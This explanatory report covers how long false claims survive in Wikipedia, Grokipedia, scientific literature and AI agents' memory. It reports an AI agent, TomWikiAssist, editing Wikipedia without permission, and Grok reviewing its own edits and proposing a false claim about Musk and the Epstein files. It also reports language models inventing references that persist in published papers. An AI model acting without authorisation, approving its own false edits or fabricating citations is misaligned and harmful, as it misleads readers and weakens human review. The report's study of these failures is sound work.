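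Kohs had repaired eight of the 30 articles in his experiment when an administrator blocked his account. Another editor then began restoring the falsehoods Kohs had removed, reasoning that editors must undo a blocked user's edits on sight.

### The ethics of planting errors in a public work

Planting false claims on Wikipedia misleads readers who never agreed to take part and wastes volunteers' time. A letter in Silicon Valley Watcher objected to Halavais's appointment as vice president of an association that sets ethical standards for internet research. *How the Professor Who Fooled Wikipedia Got Caught by Reddit* (Appelbaum, 2012) reports that T. Mills Kelly, a professor who encouraged students to create online hoaxes, also angered many people.

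Magnus limited the harm in both tests by removing the remaining claims after 48 hours, according to Scientific American's *Wikipedia at 25*, so the tests can't show how much longer those claims would have lasted. Kohs learned more about long survival but exposed far more readers to the errors. The owner of a private store can avoid much of this conflict between limiting harm and measuring long survival by planting errors in a copy that nobody relies on, as long as the usual reviewers work on it as they normally would.

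### Text written by AI

In March 2026, English Wikipedia's editors voted 44 to 2 to stop people using language models to write or rewrite the substance of articles, according to *The draft with nothing behind it* (2026) by Notabilias, a company that drafts Wikipedia submissions. Editors may still use a model to polish their own writing or help with translation (InternetUA, *Нема довіри. Вікіпедія не дозволить штучному інтелекту редагувати статті*, 2026). Editors also blocked TomWikiAssist, an AI agent that had been editing without permission. Jimmy Wales, Wikipedia's co-founder, said in June that AI could not be trusted to edit articles directly but that agents could usefully alert editors to news they would otherwise miss.

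WikiProject AI Cleanup, a volunteer group that began in 2023, does much of the work of finding AI text. Le Fil IA's *Comment les éditeurs de Wikipédia font en sorte que l'encyclopédie reste rédigée* (2026), an AI-written summary of an interview with the group's co-founder Ellia Lebleu, describes how the signs of such text have changed. Early AI articles contained stock phrases such as "stands as a testament" and sections headed "Why is it important?". By 2025, volunteers were relying more on sentence patterns, which are weak evidence individually but stronger when many appear together. They also look at editors' behavior, such as posting five articles of several thousand words each in five minutes.

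These signs show who or what wrote a passage, but not whether it is true. An editor may delete a false claim because it sounds like a chatbot, without noticing the error, and leave another that doesn't. Invented citations make false claims even harder to catch. According to Notabilias, a reviewer can see when a citation is missing, but an invented one looks fine until someone tries to open the source.

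No published study appears to measure how long AI-written false claims last on Wikipedia. A list of the text that volunteers have deleted would leave out whatever they haven't found yet, as the list of hoaxes does.

There is better evidence that AI can find errors that people overlook. For *AI finds errors in 90% of Wikipedia's best articles* (2025), Tilman Bayer asked ChatGPT 5 every day for a month to find an error in that day's featured article, which editors had judged to be among Wikipedia's best. Bayer accepted at least one error as valid in 28 of the 31 articles and corrected 35 errors. Tracing each error through its page's history would show how long it had lasted. Contradictions between articles can also reveal errors. A study covered by The Signpost (2025) found that at least 3.3% of English Wikipedia's facts contradict another fact there.

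### When the reviewers are agents

Wikipedia's record of removing errors depends on practices that its community developed partly in response to criticism. Magnus wrote in *It took me years to write it* (2023) that a chatbot "doesn't have culture and practices in the same way", so whoever runs an agent-maintained store has to supply them. The most important practice for dwell time is patrol, in which editors check recent changes. If a memory system saves notes without a second check, there is no reason to expect most of its errors to disappear on the first day.

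A reviewing agent should also see more than the text of a note. Agents can write tidy, well-linked prose whether or not it is true, and Kumar and colleagues' classifier could not use appearance alone to identify hoaxes that looked like true articles. The author's history helped on Wikipedia, but it helps less in a store where one agent writes everything. If a log recorded which session produced each note, a reviewer who found one false note could check everything else from that session, in the same kind of search that exposed Magnus's claims.

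Frequent reading is a poor substitute for review. Scientific American reports that human page views on Wikipedia fell by about 8% over certain months of 2025 compared with 2024, and warns that fewer visits mean slower corrections. Agents that read a knowledge store may correct nothing, as in Mehtiyev and colleagues' experiments. Ten thousand reads by agents with no instruction to report errors may lead to fewer corrections than one scheduled check.

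Agents that make corrections need rules based on a claim's content as well as on who changed it. The editor who restored Kohs's falsehoods was following a rule about blocked accounts, and an agent with the same rule could restore hundreds of false claims in minutes. Requiring the agent to check each claim before undoing an edit would prevent that. Requiring editors to give evidence before dismissing a warning might have ended the *Mustelodon* hoax in 2008.

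## How Grokipedia corrects itself, and what happened when it stopped

Grokipedia is the largest public knowledge store that a language model both writes and corrects. xAI launched it on October 27, 2025, with about 885,000 articles, and by August 2026 its landing page listed more than 6 million. xAI's model, Grok, also accepts or rejects every proposed correction, a job that volunteers share on Wikipedia.

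Many Grokipedia articles began as copies of Wikipedia pages. *Wikipedia and Grokipedia* (Hadad, Loru and colleagues, 2026) matched nearly all the early articles to Wikipedia pages with the same title. Grok had copied some word for word and rewritten others. Any error in a copied page was copied too, and if a Wikipedia editor later fixes the original, the copy stays wrong until Grok revises it.

### The path of a correction

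Readers can't edit Grokipedia directly, but they can suggest an edit by highlighting a passage, describing the change they want and citing sources. The suggestion appears in the article's public log as "in review". Grok marks it "approved" or "rejected" and gives reasons, and an approved change becomes "implemented" once it is in the article. According to *Anyone can try to edit Grokipedia 0.2*, the log includes the time, the suggestion and the decision but doesn't show where Grok changed the text.

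Grok also suggests edits and reviews them itself. The Tow Center for Digital Journalism at Columbia University analyzed the edits, and CJR's *Grok Is Now Editing Itself* (2026) reports that Grok's own suggestions rose sharply in December 2025 and eventually made up more than three-quarters of all suggestions. Grok accepted about two-thirds of its own suggestions and 70% of those from people.

These acceptance rates are weak evidence of accuracy. Grok may reject a proposal for reasons unrelated to whether it is true. For example, it rejected its own proposal to mention that the politician Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez had refused an interview, on the grounds that the episode was too minor. Some of Grok's proposals were also false. On January 31, 2026, it proposed adding to Elon Musk's article that his name had never appeared in the files on Jeffrey Epstein, although it appeared several times in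 a batch released the day before. CJR doesn't report whether Grok approved the addition, but when the same model proposes and reviews an edit, the reviewer may well have the same gaps in its information.

The median suggested edit to Grokipedia received a decision in about three minutes, according to a Tow Center finding cited in *Grokipedia Stopped Reviewing Edits in April. It Didn’t Tell Anyone* (DiResta and Robertson, 2026).

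### One correction, traced

Charlie Savage, a New York Times reporter, found that Grokipedia's article about him described news articles that don't exist and disputes that never took place. One passage said that on August 4, 2020, a National Review writer had accused Savage of selectively quoting a plea agreement in a July 30 Times article. The agreement, made by former FBI lawyer Kevin Clinesmith, did not exist until August 19.

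Savage (2026) describes in *Fixing Grokipedia’s Fake News* how the passage was removed. He had listed the errors in a blog post in January 2026. A reader using the name Virginia Belmont, who described herself as an experienced Wikipedia editor, asked Grok to check the post and make any necessary corrections. Grok refused on the grounds that the request was too vague and the only source was the article's subject.

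Savage considers that policy reasonable in general, but it works badly for invented events. Anyone can find a source for the correct date of the attack on Pearl Harbor, but no independent source confirms that a particular invented quarrel never happened.

Belmont's second request dealt only with the plea agreement and included a Justice Department press release showing when Clinesmith entered his plea. Grok deleted the passage and this time accepted the same blog post as reliable evidence. Savage then made further requests himself and eventually got Grok to fix or delete most of the false claims.

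Grok had seen the blog post both times. The difference was the wording of the request and a dated document that the invented story happened to contradict. A fabrication with no dates might have been much harder to remove.

### Why three minutes is not a dwell time

The three-minute median measures the time from a suggestion to a decision. It leaves out the time before anyone made the suggestion, and it counts rejections, so Belmont's first request would count as a quick decision even though the error stayed. It also covers spam, vandalism and proposals to add news.

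Many false claims probably never receive a suggestion. DiResta and Robertson assembled a sample of more than 300,000 pages, chosen to include the most viewed, and found at least one suggestion on 34,519 of them. If they checked every page in the sample, nearly nine in ten had none. More than half of all contributors submitted only one suggestion, while 13 users submitted 42.6% of the total, so which errors get reported depends a good deal on what interests those 13 people.

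Early contributors also tended not to focus on the pages most likely to become outdated. Hadad and colleagues compared suggestions on Grokipedia with edits to the same 845 pages on Wikipedia in late October and November 2025. Wikipedia's editors focused on pages in the news, such as those about people who had just died or taken office, while Grokipedia's contributors favored long-running subjects such as Musk's companies, Adolf Hitler and climate change. Pages in the news most need someone to report changes, because a death or an appointment immediately makes existing claims false. The study covers only the first weeks of editing, so the pattern may have changed since.

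Counts of Grokipedia's errors show that many remain, but not how long they have lasted. In *Elon Musk’s Grokipedia is littered with mistakes*, the journalist Bill Adair (2026) reports 32 errors in the 5,600-word article about himself, which was labeled as fact-checked by Grok. He classes only seven of them as details that Grok seemed to make up. He found no errors in Wikipedia's 700-word article about him. A second Grokipedia article merges him with a baseball player of the same name who died in 2002. Saeed and Razniewski compared Grokipedia with the encyclopedia they had generated from a model's memory on 1,000 of Wikipedia's most-edited topics, and found Grokipedia less factual.

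### How two researchers established that correction had stopped

In mid-2026, Renée DiResta noticed that some suggestions had been in review for more than six weeks. Grok might have been avoiding sensitive topics, so she and Ronald Robertson suggested an uncontroversial edit, which said that SpaceX had launched its initial public offering (IPO) on June 12. Other users had been suggesting the same change since the day after the IPO, and all the suggestions were still in review.

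They then looked at popular pages, assuming Grok would deal with those first. Grokipedia publishes no ranking, but its search box lists the most-viewed pages that match a word. Robertson entered the 10,000 most common words from page titles, which produced the pair's 300,000 pages. Of these, 34,519 had suggestions, 225,496 in total, and Grok had made no decisions on them in the previous three months. On the ChatGPT article, Grok had approved 12 suggestions on April 24 and decided none of those submitted afterward. Decisions had also stopped on the article about a second-division football club.

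The log might have shown no new decisions because Grok had stopped editing, or because the log had broken while Grok kept editing. *Grokipedia's Deafening Silence with Renée DiResta* (Klonick, DiResta and Patja, 2026) discusses how researchers checked this by comparing the text of about 480 pages that the Wayback Machine, an archive of the web, had captured both before and after April 24. None had changed. If 1% of such pages had changed between captures, the chance of finding no changes in 480 would be less than 1%. The archive probably favors well-known pages, but an active editor would be likely to update those first, so this bias strengthens the conclusion that Grok had stopped editing.

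The parts of the process stopped at different times. The site's public feed of edits was working on January 12 but returned an error by March 5. Grok's own suggestions, which made up 57.8% of the suggestions in the sample, ended in stages between March and mid-April. These suggestions were the most likely way to catch errors that no reader had reported, and they ended weeks before Grok stopped reviewing.

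Spam did not cause the halt, as far as DiResta and Robertson could tell. Submitters labeled 97% of the suggestions as factual updates, and before the halt Grok approved 76.5% of these.

By August, 13,002 suggestions were waiting. New ones had arrived at an average of 216 a week since April, or about 3,200 in total. Unless the two figures cover different pages, most of the backlog was older than the freeze. That would be another reason to distrust the three-minute median, which covers only completed decisions.

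xAI made no announcement, and people kept reading. DiResta and Robertson cite estimates of 6.7 million visits in June 2026 and, from an analysis published in March, about 356,000 citations of Grokipedia in the answers of ChatGPT and other AI systems.

### Approvals that turned into rejections

The freeze was easier to establish than the history before it. Grokipedia seems to have had a mass rewrite on March 14. The site ties each suggestion to the passage the reader highlighted, and the rewrite removed many of those passages. The logging system then changed earlier approvals to rejections, with the message "Highlighted section not found".

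For example, the Tow Center's copy of the log lists ten approved edits from launch week to the article on the actress Prunella Scales. The live site now lists nine of them as rejected, although their content appears to be in the article. If those edits corrected errors, a researcher who used only the live log would record nine errors as uncorrected when they had lasted a few days at most. Enough cases like this would make the survival curve far too high.

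A rewrite can also remove a false claim, or bring one back, without any suggestion. The log would have no entry for either event, so both would be missing from the data.

DiResta and Robertson could detect the relabeling only because the Tow Center had kept its own copy. For the articles, the earliest outside record is the late October 2025 scrape for *What did Elon change?* (2025), which compared Grokipedia with Wikipedia. The scrape can show that an article contained a false claim at launch, but later captures are needed to tell when the claim disappeared. If the Wayback Machine saved a page twice in a year, that date can be narrowed only to a range of months. If there are no captures, the dwell time may be impossible to recover.

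### The restart

Updates resumed in the last days of September 2026, about 157 days after the last decisions. On September 30, CHIP Online's *Aylarca sessiz kalan Grokipedia yeniden uyandı* (2026) reported that Grok was rechecking some articles and processing readers' suggestions again. Монахова's *Grok снова начал проверять статьи в ИИ-энциклопедии Илона Маска* (2026) reported the same day that Grok had already checked the pages on Barack Obama and Musk.

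In *Slopopedia lurches back*, the blogger Camestros Felapton (2026) looked at the results a day later. Grokipedia now recorded the deaths of several people who had died since April, including the actor Sam Neill, and no longer listed Andy Burnham, who had become prime minister, as mayor of Greater Manchester. Less notable pages still had many errors, so a researcher who checked only famous subjects after the restart could wrongly conclude that Grok had caught up.

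Adair, who gave the fullest recent account on November 2, confirms the late-September restart and describes the articles as often out of date. Nobody appears to have published a count of how many of the 13,002 waiting suggestions Grok has since decided, and xAI does not appear to have explained why Grok stopped.

### What a five-month gap does to an estimate

Two of the errors described above have enough dates for a partial coding sheet.

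| Entry | Invented dispute in Savage's article | SpaceX's IPO described as upcoming |
|---|---|---|
| Type of error | False when written | Made false later |
| Start | Between October 27, 2025 and January 2026 | June 12, 2026 |
| Detection | January 2026 at the latest | June 13, 2026 at the latest |
| End | Within days of Savage's blog post | After August 6, 2026 |
| Type of ending | Deletion | Not observed |
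| Detection lag | Up to about three months | Up to one day |
| Repair lag | Probably days | At least 54 days |

In *Is Elon Musk’s Grokipedia Dead?*, Gil (2026) found the old wording still on the SpaceX page in August. Updates resumed only in late September, so the claim probably stood for at least 15 weeks.

Readers noticed the SpaceX error within a day, so almost all of its known dwell time is repair lag, and more readers would not have helped. The invented dispute probably went undetected for most of the time it was up, and Grok removed it quickly once someone made a narrow request with a dated source.

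An average measured while Grok is correcting errors can't predict how long they will last if it stops. Suppose that errors arise at a steady rate over a year, readers report every one, and Grok corrects each in one day, except during a 157-day stoppage. About 43% of the year's errors arise during the stoppage and remain for an average of 78 days until Grok restarts. The stoppage raises the mean dwell time from one day to about 35, but the median is still one day because more than half of the errors arise while Grok is working.

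The stoppage added the full 157 days to the life of each error that was already present when it began. A survival curve would spread those days across many ages and might show only a modest slowing. Plotting corrections by calendar date makes the gap obvious. A researcher can then estimate the hazard separately for the months when the process was running and report the length of the stoppage beside it.

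## How long flawed papers stand before retraction, and their copies after it

Wiki editors can change a false sentence directly, but journals normally leave a flawed paper online and attach a dated notice to it. A retraction formally withdraws the whole paper, a correction fixes a smaller problem without invalidating the study, and an expression of concern warns readers while an investigation continues. A notice doesn't change the other papers, reviews and Wikipedia articles that cite the paper. Researchers can therefore use the scientific literature to measure both how long a flawed source stands and how long its copies last afterward.

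### From a doubt to a notice

The process often starts when a reader notices a problem. In September 2026, an ecologist could find no record of a study cited in a 2024 book on restoring biodiversity, according to Retraction Watch's *Wiley investigating book chapter on biodiversity for fake references* (2026). The journal or publisher then examines the complaint, and the authors' university or another outside body may also investigate. *Slaying the Undead* (Joëts and Mignon, 2025) covers 25,480 retracted research articles. Journals or publishers had investigated 10,013 of them, and outside organizations 6,197.

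In May 2026, the editors of the *Journal of Further and Higher Education* published an editorial on academic freedom that cited works that don't exist. The publisher, Taylor & Francis, was investigating by September 8 (Retraction Watch, *Editors of higher education journal coauthor editorial with fake references*, 2026). By November 19, about six months after publication, it had retracted the editorial because the editors could not explain the references (Retraction Watch, *Publisher retracts editorial by education journal’s editors for fake references*, 2026).

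Many questioned papers carry no public notice. *High prevalence of articles with image-related problems in animal studies* identified 243 problematic papers on a type of brain hemorrhage. By July 30, 2025, publishers had corrected 55, retracted 19, attached expressions of concern to 7 and marked 5 as under investigation. If these groups don't overlap, the other 157 (65%) had no public notice. In one case, the publisher replaced an image without saying so and added a notice only months later, after the researchers complained.

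*Identification of human gene research articles with wrongly identified nucleotide sequences* found that journals had acted even less often. They had retracted 11 of 712 papers that misidentified a gene sequence, and only three of those retraction notices mentioned the wrong sequence. The study excluded papers with corrected sequences, so journals dealt with a somewhat larger share of such errors. Still, figures for the time to retraction seem to cover only a minority of flawed papers.

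### The time from publication to retraction

Venturini and colleagues put the median lag between publication and retraction at about two years for papers published in the last decade of their data, which ends with 2021. The figure is approximate because they counted in whole calendar years. Joëts and Mignon found a similar median of 640 days and a mean of 1,045 days, but the lags varied widely. Journals retracted a quarter of the papers within 285 days and another quarter after more than 1,387 days. The longest lag was 81 years.

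Not all of these lags are dwell times of false claims. Joëts and Mignon's sample includes 6,913 papers with duplication or plagiarism, and a plagiarized finding can be true.

Retraction appears to have become much faster. *Retractions Occurring More Quickly*, by Palmer, describes a 2013 study that found a mean lag of 49.82 months for papers from before 2002 and 23.82 months for later ones. The researchers warned that some recent flawed papers may still be undetected.

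This is the right truncation described earlier, and it could produce nearly all of the fall from 50 to 24 months without any journal becoming faster. Suppose that journals publish the same number of flawed papers every month for ten years, and that the lag to retraction follows an exponential curve with a constant mean of 50 months, like the software vulnerability lifetimes above. At the end of the ten years, the papers already retracted would have a mean lag of about 27 months. Real lags may follow a different curve, so this doesn't rule out that journals also became faster.

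The same problem affects Venturini and colleagues' finding that the median lag fell from about 21 years for papers published in 1992 to about two years recently. Their data run to October 2025, so a 1992 paper could have a lag of up to 33 years but a 2021 paper no more than four. Journals also retracted few papers in the 1990s, so they may have retracted some of the oldest papers only after retraction became more common. It would be fairer to compare the share of flawed papers retracted within, say, two years, but nobody knows how many flawed papers each period produced.

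### What goes with faster or slower retraction

Joëts and Mignon estimated how the lag varies with each feature of a paper, holding the other recorded features constant. The table converts their results into percentage differences. It compares papers with each of the four types of fault to papers withdrawn for unspecified reasons.

| Feature | Time to retraction |
|---|---|
| Problems with data | 51% longer |
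| Plagiarism or duplication | 13% longer |
| Problems with results | 4% longer |
| Problems with references | 17% shorter |
| Investigation by the journal or publisher | 16% longer |
| Twice as many authors | 6% longer |
| Publisher on a list of "predatory" firms, which tend to skip proper peer review | 24% shorter |
| Paywalled journal | 29% shorter |
| Publication one year later | 7% shorter |

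The differences between faults make sense, because checking whether someone invented data takes longer than looking up a reference. The paywall result deserves less weight because only 841 papers, about 3% of the sample, counted as paywalled. That seems too few, given how many journals charge for access. The effect of publication year may arise partly because the sample can't yet include the slow retractions of recent papers.

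Time to retraction varied more by country than by field. Papers from Eastern Europe took about twice as long to be retracted as those from Northern Europe, while differences between fields were not significant overall. All these comparisons cover only retracted papers, so they can't show which features keep a paper from being retracted at all.

Publicity may help get flawed papers corrected or retracted. In 2014, *Internet publicity of data problems in the bioscience literature* reported that papers whose problems were discussed online were about seven times as likely to be corrected or retracted as papers whose problems stayed private. People may have been more willing to discuss the clearest cases publicly, which would exaggerate the effect.

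Publishers also retract papers in batches. In 2023 they retracted more than 10,000, most from the publisher Hindawi. Papers in a batch get the same retraction date whatever their age, so one publisher's decision can shift a whole year's median time to retraction. Neither Venturini and colleagues nor Joëts and Mignon estimate this effect. A researcher could measure it by recalculating the median without the largest batches and clustering the rest by publisher.

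### Citations that continue after retraction

Even a quickly retracted paper can be cited for years. Joëts and Mignon give the example of a paper that appeared in May 2020. The journal retracted it in June, but by February 2025 it had 1,872 citations. Some of these probably discuss the retraction, so the total overstates how many authors relied on the paper.

Reading the sentences around citations gives a better measure. *Continued use of retracted papers* covers 7,813 retracted papers listed in PubMed, a database of biomedical research. Of 13,252 passages that cited one of them after its retraction, 722 (5.4%) acknowledged the retraction.

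Systematic reviews, which combine the results of many studies, can spread a flawed result further because doctors and policymakers rely on them. *Retracted publications in pharmacy systematic reviews* found that such reviews had cited 283 retracted papers 1,096 times. Those papers had stood for an average of 7.0 years before retraction, compared with 3.2 years for retracted papers that the reviews hadn't cited. A paper that stands longer has more time to collect citations, so this difference doesn't show that citation delays retraction.

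Automated databases copy errors too. Five gene databases that use text mining to extract information from papers each included between 1 and 207 of the 712 papers with wrong gene sequences.

### Retracted papers cited on Wikipedia

*The Persistence of Retracted Papers on Wikipedia* (Shi, Yu and colleagues, 2026) has the most detailed evidence on how long copies last. It covers 1,181 citations of 833 retracted papers on 900 pages of the English edition. Editors had added 608 of the citations (51.5%) before the retraction and 237 (20.1%) afterward without mentioning it, so 845 (71.6%) needed repair. The other 28.4% mentioned the retraction from the start.

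The researchers measured the time from the retraction, or from when an editor added the citation if that was later, until an editor removed the citation or put a visible warning in the article's text. A warning in the reference list alone did not count, because many readers never look there. They excluded 83 citations that editors had dealt with before the retraction. Of the remaining 762, editors had repaired 484 by October 24, 2024, and the researchers treated the other 278 as censored.

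The Kaplan-Meier median was 1,344 days, or 3.68 years. If detection means that someone knows the paper is flawed, all of this is repair lag, because a public notice already existed when timing began. The figure excludes any time the citation stood before the retraction. Suppose an editor cites a paper in January 2014, the journal retracts it in January 2018, and another editor removes the citation in September 2021. Shi and colleagues would record about 3.7 years, although the citation stood for 7.7. Papers in their sample had typically stood for 5.3 years before retraction, so the uncounted time may often be long.

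The median varied greatly by field.

| Field | Citations | Median time to repair |
|---|---|---|
| Physical sciences | 100 | 228 days |
| Social sciences | 60 | 724 days |
| Health sciences | 324 | 1,846 days |
| Life sciences | 278 | 2,720 days |

The paper reports that 67.3% of citations were still unrepaired after 1,000 days, which is hard to reconcile with the overall median of 1,344 days. For the unrepaired share to fall to 50% by day 1,344, editors would have had to repair about a quarter of the remaining citations in less than a year, yet the researchers describe repairs as quick at first and slow later.

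The median may also be too long because of how the researchers found citations. They used records from Crossref, which registers papers and periodically scans Wikipedia for links to them. They would have missed any citation that an editor removed before a scan reached the page.

Shi and colleagues used a Cox model to find which features were associated with faster repair. In the next table, a hazard ratio above 1 means faster repair. For the three features that are counts, the ratio compares citations whose counts differ by one standard deviation on a logarithmic scale.

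| Feature | Hazard ratio |
|---|---|
| A program called RetractionBot had flagged the citation | 2.34 |
| The paper was free to read | 1.68 |
| The article described the paper as disputed when first citing it | 1.63 |
| More posts about the paper on Twitter/X | 1.62 |
| More Wikipedia categories on the page | 1.27 |
| More citations in academic papers | 0.85 |

The advantage of attention on Twitter/X faded with time, to a ratio of about 1.3 after 1,000 days in the model. The number of people who had edited the page made no significant difference. Having many editors may not help if none of them learns of the retraction. These are associations, so they don't prove that changing a feature would speed up repair.

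A Wikipedia sentence that cites a retracted paper may still be true. Only about half the citations in the sample were to papers retracted for fraud, error or unreliable results, and other research may support the same claim. The study therefore measures how long a withdrawn source stays in use rather than how long a false claim lasts. Some of the repairs it counts may also not work for AI readers, since Shi and colleagues cite research suggesting that language models may repeat a retracted finding even when the text says the paper was retracted.

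### References to works that don't exist

Language models have added a new kind of error to scientific papers, references to works that do not exist. Such a reference is false from the day the paper appears, and readers can usually expose it by looking it up.

Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, checked 111 million references in 2.5 million papers. Some real references can't be matched to any database, so they measured the rise in the unmatched share since before language models came into wide use. By August 2025, this rise amounted to 0.21% to 0.39% of references in three of the four archives they studied and 1.91% in SSRN, which holds mainly social science and law papers. They estimated that papers from 2025 in the four archives would contain 146,932 invented references, mostly a few to a paper.

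Checks before publication removed few invented references. Zhao and colleagues followed 2,241 papers from bioRxiv, where biologists post drafts, to publication in journals. The journal versions still contained 85.3% of the invented references in the drafts.

Maxim Topaz of Columbia University led another large check for invented references, published in *The Lancet* in May 2026. He described it in an interview with 林 (2026), in *AI催生生物医学科研危机？*. His team examined 2,471,758 papers in PubMed Central, a free archive of biomedical papers. The rate of invented references rose from about 4 per 10,000 papers in 2023 to 56.9 in early 2026. When the team checked, 98.4% of the affected papers had neither a correction nor a retraction.

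The two studies found the same trend but very different rates. Zhao and colleagues' rate for PubMed Central was 0.27% of references, or nearly 1,400 references per 10,000 papers at about 51 references per paper. That is more than 20 times Topaz's figure. Differences in method probably explain much of the gap. Topaz's team looked for individual fabrications and had people check the results, while Zhao and colleagues' estimate would also include references that went unmatched for any other reason that had become more common since 2022.

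The 98.4% is also a snapshot. Invented references became common only from mid-2024, so many of the affected papers were less than two years old, and journals may still correct them.

Smaller studies found similar growth:

- Sakai, Kamigaito and Watanabe (2026), in *HalluCitation Matters*, found nearly 300 affected papers at three language-technology conferences in 2024 and 2025, half of them at the most recent one.
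- *Testing Our Foundations* (2026) confirmed 3 invented references in the 2025 proceedings of a computing education conference and 17 in the 2026 proceedings.

The table below lists a few cases with dates. The first three rows come from 李 and 梅's *谁的锅？* (2026), and the fourth comes from Retraction Watch's *A year later, Springer Nature journal hasn’t updated article with fake reference* (2026).

| Paper | Published | Outcome | Time uncorrected |
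|---|---|---|---|
| Commentary on the aging brain in *PNAS* | September 29, 2025 | Retracted July 6, 2026 | 280 days |
| Study of fertility in Hong Kong | About October 2025 | Retracted December 15, 2025 | About 2 months |
| Paper on biased algorithms in the *Journal of Medical Ethics* | September 2025 | Retracted May 28, 2026 | About 8 months |
| Paper in a pharmacy journal, *DARU* | November 2025 | Not updated by November 4, 2026 | About a year or more |

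In the *PNAS* case, the authors had asked Microsoft Copilot to turn a list of PubMed IDs into formatted references and didn't check the result. The three retractions took less than the usual two years, but all three made the news, so we can't tell from them how long a typical invented reference lasts.

Queen and Zou (2026), in *The shelf life of LLM findings*, repeated a 2023 test in which 55% of ChatGPT's citations were fake. They found that recent models rarely invent citations, though some still do. Better models may reduce the number of new fake citations, but they don't remove the ones already in print.

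Those references can also spread. Zhao and colleagues found that Google Scholar, a search engine for academic papers, lists a growing number of invented works because other papers have cited them. An author who looks up such a reference may find an entry and conclude that the work exists. The researchers' own method accepts a title as real if Google Scholar shows that several papers have cited it, so it may miss the most widely copied invented works.

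### Separate clocks for a source and its copies

A source and its copies are corrected separately. For each copy, a researcher should record its start and end dates and the date the source was corrected, which shows how much of the copy's dwell time passed after a correction was available. Shi and colleagues measured only the time after the source's correction, and Joëts and Mignon measured only how long the source stood uncorrected, so adding their medians would not give the total life of a false claim.

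These delays may not be as long in agent-maintained stores. A publisher may spend months investigating before it retracts a paper, whereas an agent with permission to edit its notes can delete a false one immediately. Agent-maintained stores are more likely to share the problem of copies that stay false after the source is corrected, as with the billing note and its copy in AGENTS.md. To prevent this, someone has to record where a claim is copied and check each copy.

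## Following a planted error through an agent's memory

A researcher can copy an agent's memory, plant an error in one copy, and take both copies through the same conversation to see what difference the error makes. This makes an agent's memory easier to study than Wikipedia, whose history nobody can rerun without a particular hoax. Two experiments from 2026 used this method. One followed a single error for 12 turns, and the other planted errors at different steps of a memory system to see which ones reached an answer.

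### One error, four versions of a conversation

In *When Errors Become Memories*, Xiao, Wang and colleagues (2026) built 144 conversations of 15 turns each, where a turn is one question and its answer. A language model played the user. At turn 3, the researchers replaced the assistant's reply with one of two versions that differed only in one claim, which was true in one version and false in the other.

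A false reply can affect later replies in two ways. Suppose a user's weekly meeting is on Tuesday, but a reply says Thursday. The memory system may save the wrong day, or the user may believe it and base the next question on it. The researchers ran each conversation four times to separate these two effects.

| Run | Reply given to the memory system | Reply the user responds to |
|---|---|---|
| Clean | Tuesday | Tuesday |
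| Memory only | Thursday | Tuesday |
| Conversation only | Tuesday | Thursday |
| Both | Thursday | Thursday |

After turn 3, each run continued without interference, so an error that entered only through the conversation could still reach the memory later, for example if the user repeated it.

Let Y be the share of conversations in which the error appears at a given turn. The effects are:

total effect = Y(both) − Y(clean)

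memory effect = Y(memory only) − Y(clean)

conversation effect = Y(conversation only) − Y(clean)

interaction = total effect − memory effect − conversation effect

If the error appears in 60% of the "both" runs, 50% of the "memory only" runs, 20% of the "conversation only" runs and 2% of the clean runs, the total effect is 0.58, the memory effect 0.48 and the conversation effect 0.18. The interaction is −0.08. It is negative because some conversations would have produced the error by either route, and each of these counts only once toward the total effect.

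An error may remain in memory without appearing in a reply, so Xiao and colleagues checked the text of the memory, the assistant's ordinary replies, and its answers to a direct question about the subject. They also compared the probabilities the model gave to the false and true answers, which can reveal a leaning that never appears in its replies.

### How quickly the error faded

Two small models, Qwen2.5-7B and OLMo3-7B, gave the answers. One turn after the false reply, the total effect on Qwen's ordinary replies was 0.584, meaning that the share of them containing the error was 58.4 percentage points higher than in the clean run. Twelve turns after it, the effect had fallen to 0.040. For OLMo, the effect fell from 0.642 to 0.067.

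The models repeated the error more often and for longer when asked about it directly. On direct questions, the total effect one turn after the false reply was 0.944 for Qwen and 0.767 for OLMo. From the third turn onward, Qwen still gave the false answer to these questions an average of 17.8 percentage points more often than in the clean run. One turn after the false reply, the error also made the false answer more probable relative to the true one, by a factor of about 6.6 per token (a word or part of a word) for Qwen and 3.1 for OLMo.

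A false claim can stay in memory without affecting the agent's ordinary replies, because a conversation usually moves on to other subjects. Someone who judged the memory by those replies would have thought the error was almost gone. The billing note can likewise stay in memory without affecting anything between monthly billing runs.

The total effect on the text of the memory is close to a survival curve, with age counted in turns, except that an error can come back after it leaves the memory. The effect starts at 1.0 because the researchers kept only conversations in which the false reply put the error into memory and the true reply didn't. That left 125 of the 144 conversations for Qwen and 120 for OLMo.

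How long the error persisted depended on how the memory worked. The main system rewrote a running text after every turn, and the share of memories containing the error fell steadily. A second system stored each turn as a separate entry and retrieved the three entries that shared the most words with the current question. The false entry stayed in memory, so the effect remained high for all 12 turns.

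These results don't establish that rewriting is the safer design. The AI judge counted an error only if the text stated, assumed or relied on the whole false claim, so silently dropping or diluting the claim looked the same as correcting it. The measures also track only the error, and true facts may have faded from the rewritten memory just as quickly. Rewriting can also carry a false claim forward, as it did with the pot in *KEEPER*.

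The memory route had a larger effect than the conversation route on everything except ordinary replies, where their effects were closer. The conversation route's effect depended more on whether later questions returned to the subject. Errors about the user's preferences lasted longest in Qwen, and errors about plans lasted longest in OLMo. That difference could easily be chance, because there were only about 20 conversations per model for each kind of claim.

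The judge was also a Qwen model, so Xiao and colleagues had a different model, GLM-5.2, redo all 35,280 verdicts. The two models agreed on 91.9% (kappa 0.71). GLM-5.2 found fewer errors overall, but all 72 total effects kept their direction, so the pattern of decline is more trustworthy than the exact levels.

### Repairing the memory, the conversation or both

In another test with Qwen and the rewritten memory, the researchers made a single repair just before the third turn after the false reply. They restored the memory, the conversation or both to a state without the error, then asked direct questions at each remaining turn.

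| Repair | Average remaining effect | Reduction |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.178 | |
| Conversation only | 0.129 | 27.5% |
| Memory only | 0.053 | 70.2% |
| Both | 0.003 | 98.3% |

The two separate reductions add up to 97.7%, almost the same as the reduction from repairing both together. Repairing only the memory left about 30% of the effect, because the agent could still see the earlier exchange. A maintainer who deletes a false note should also end any open session in which the agent has used it.

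The conditions for this repair were unusually favorable because the researchers knew exactly what the error was and stepped in almost immediately. A maintainer who finds a false note after two months has to work out which other notes came from it.

### Planting errors at each step of a memory system

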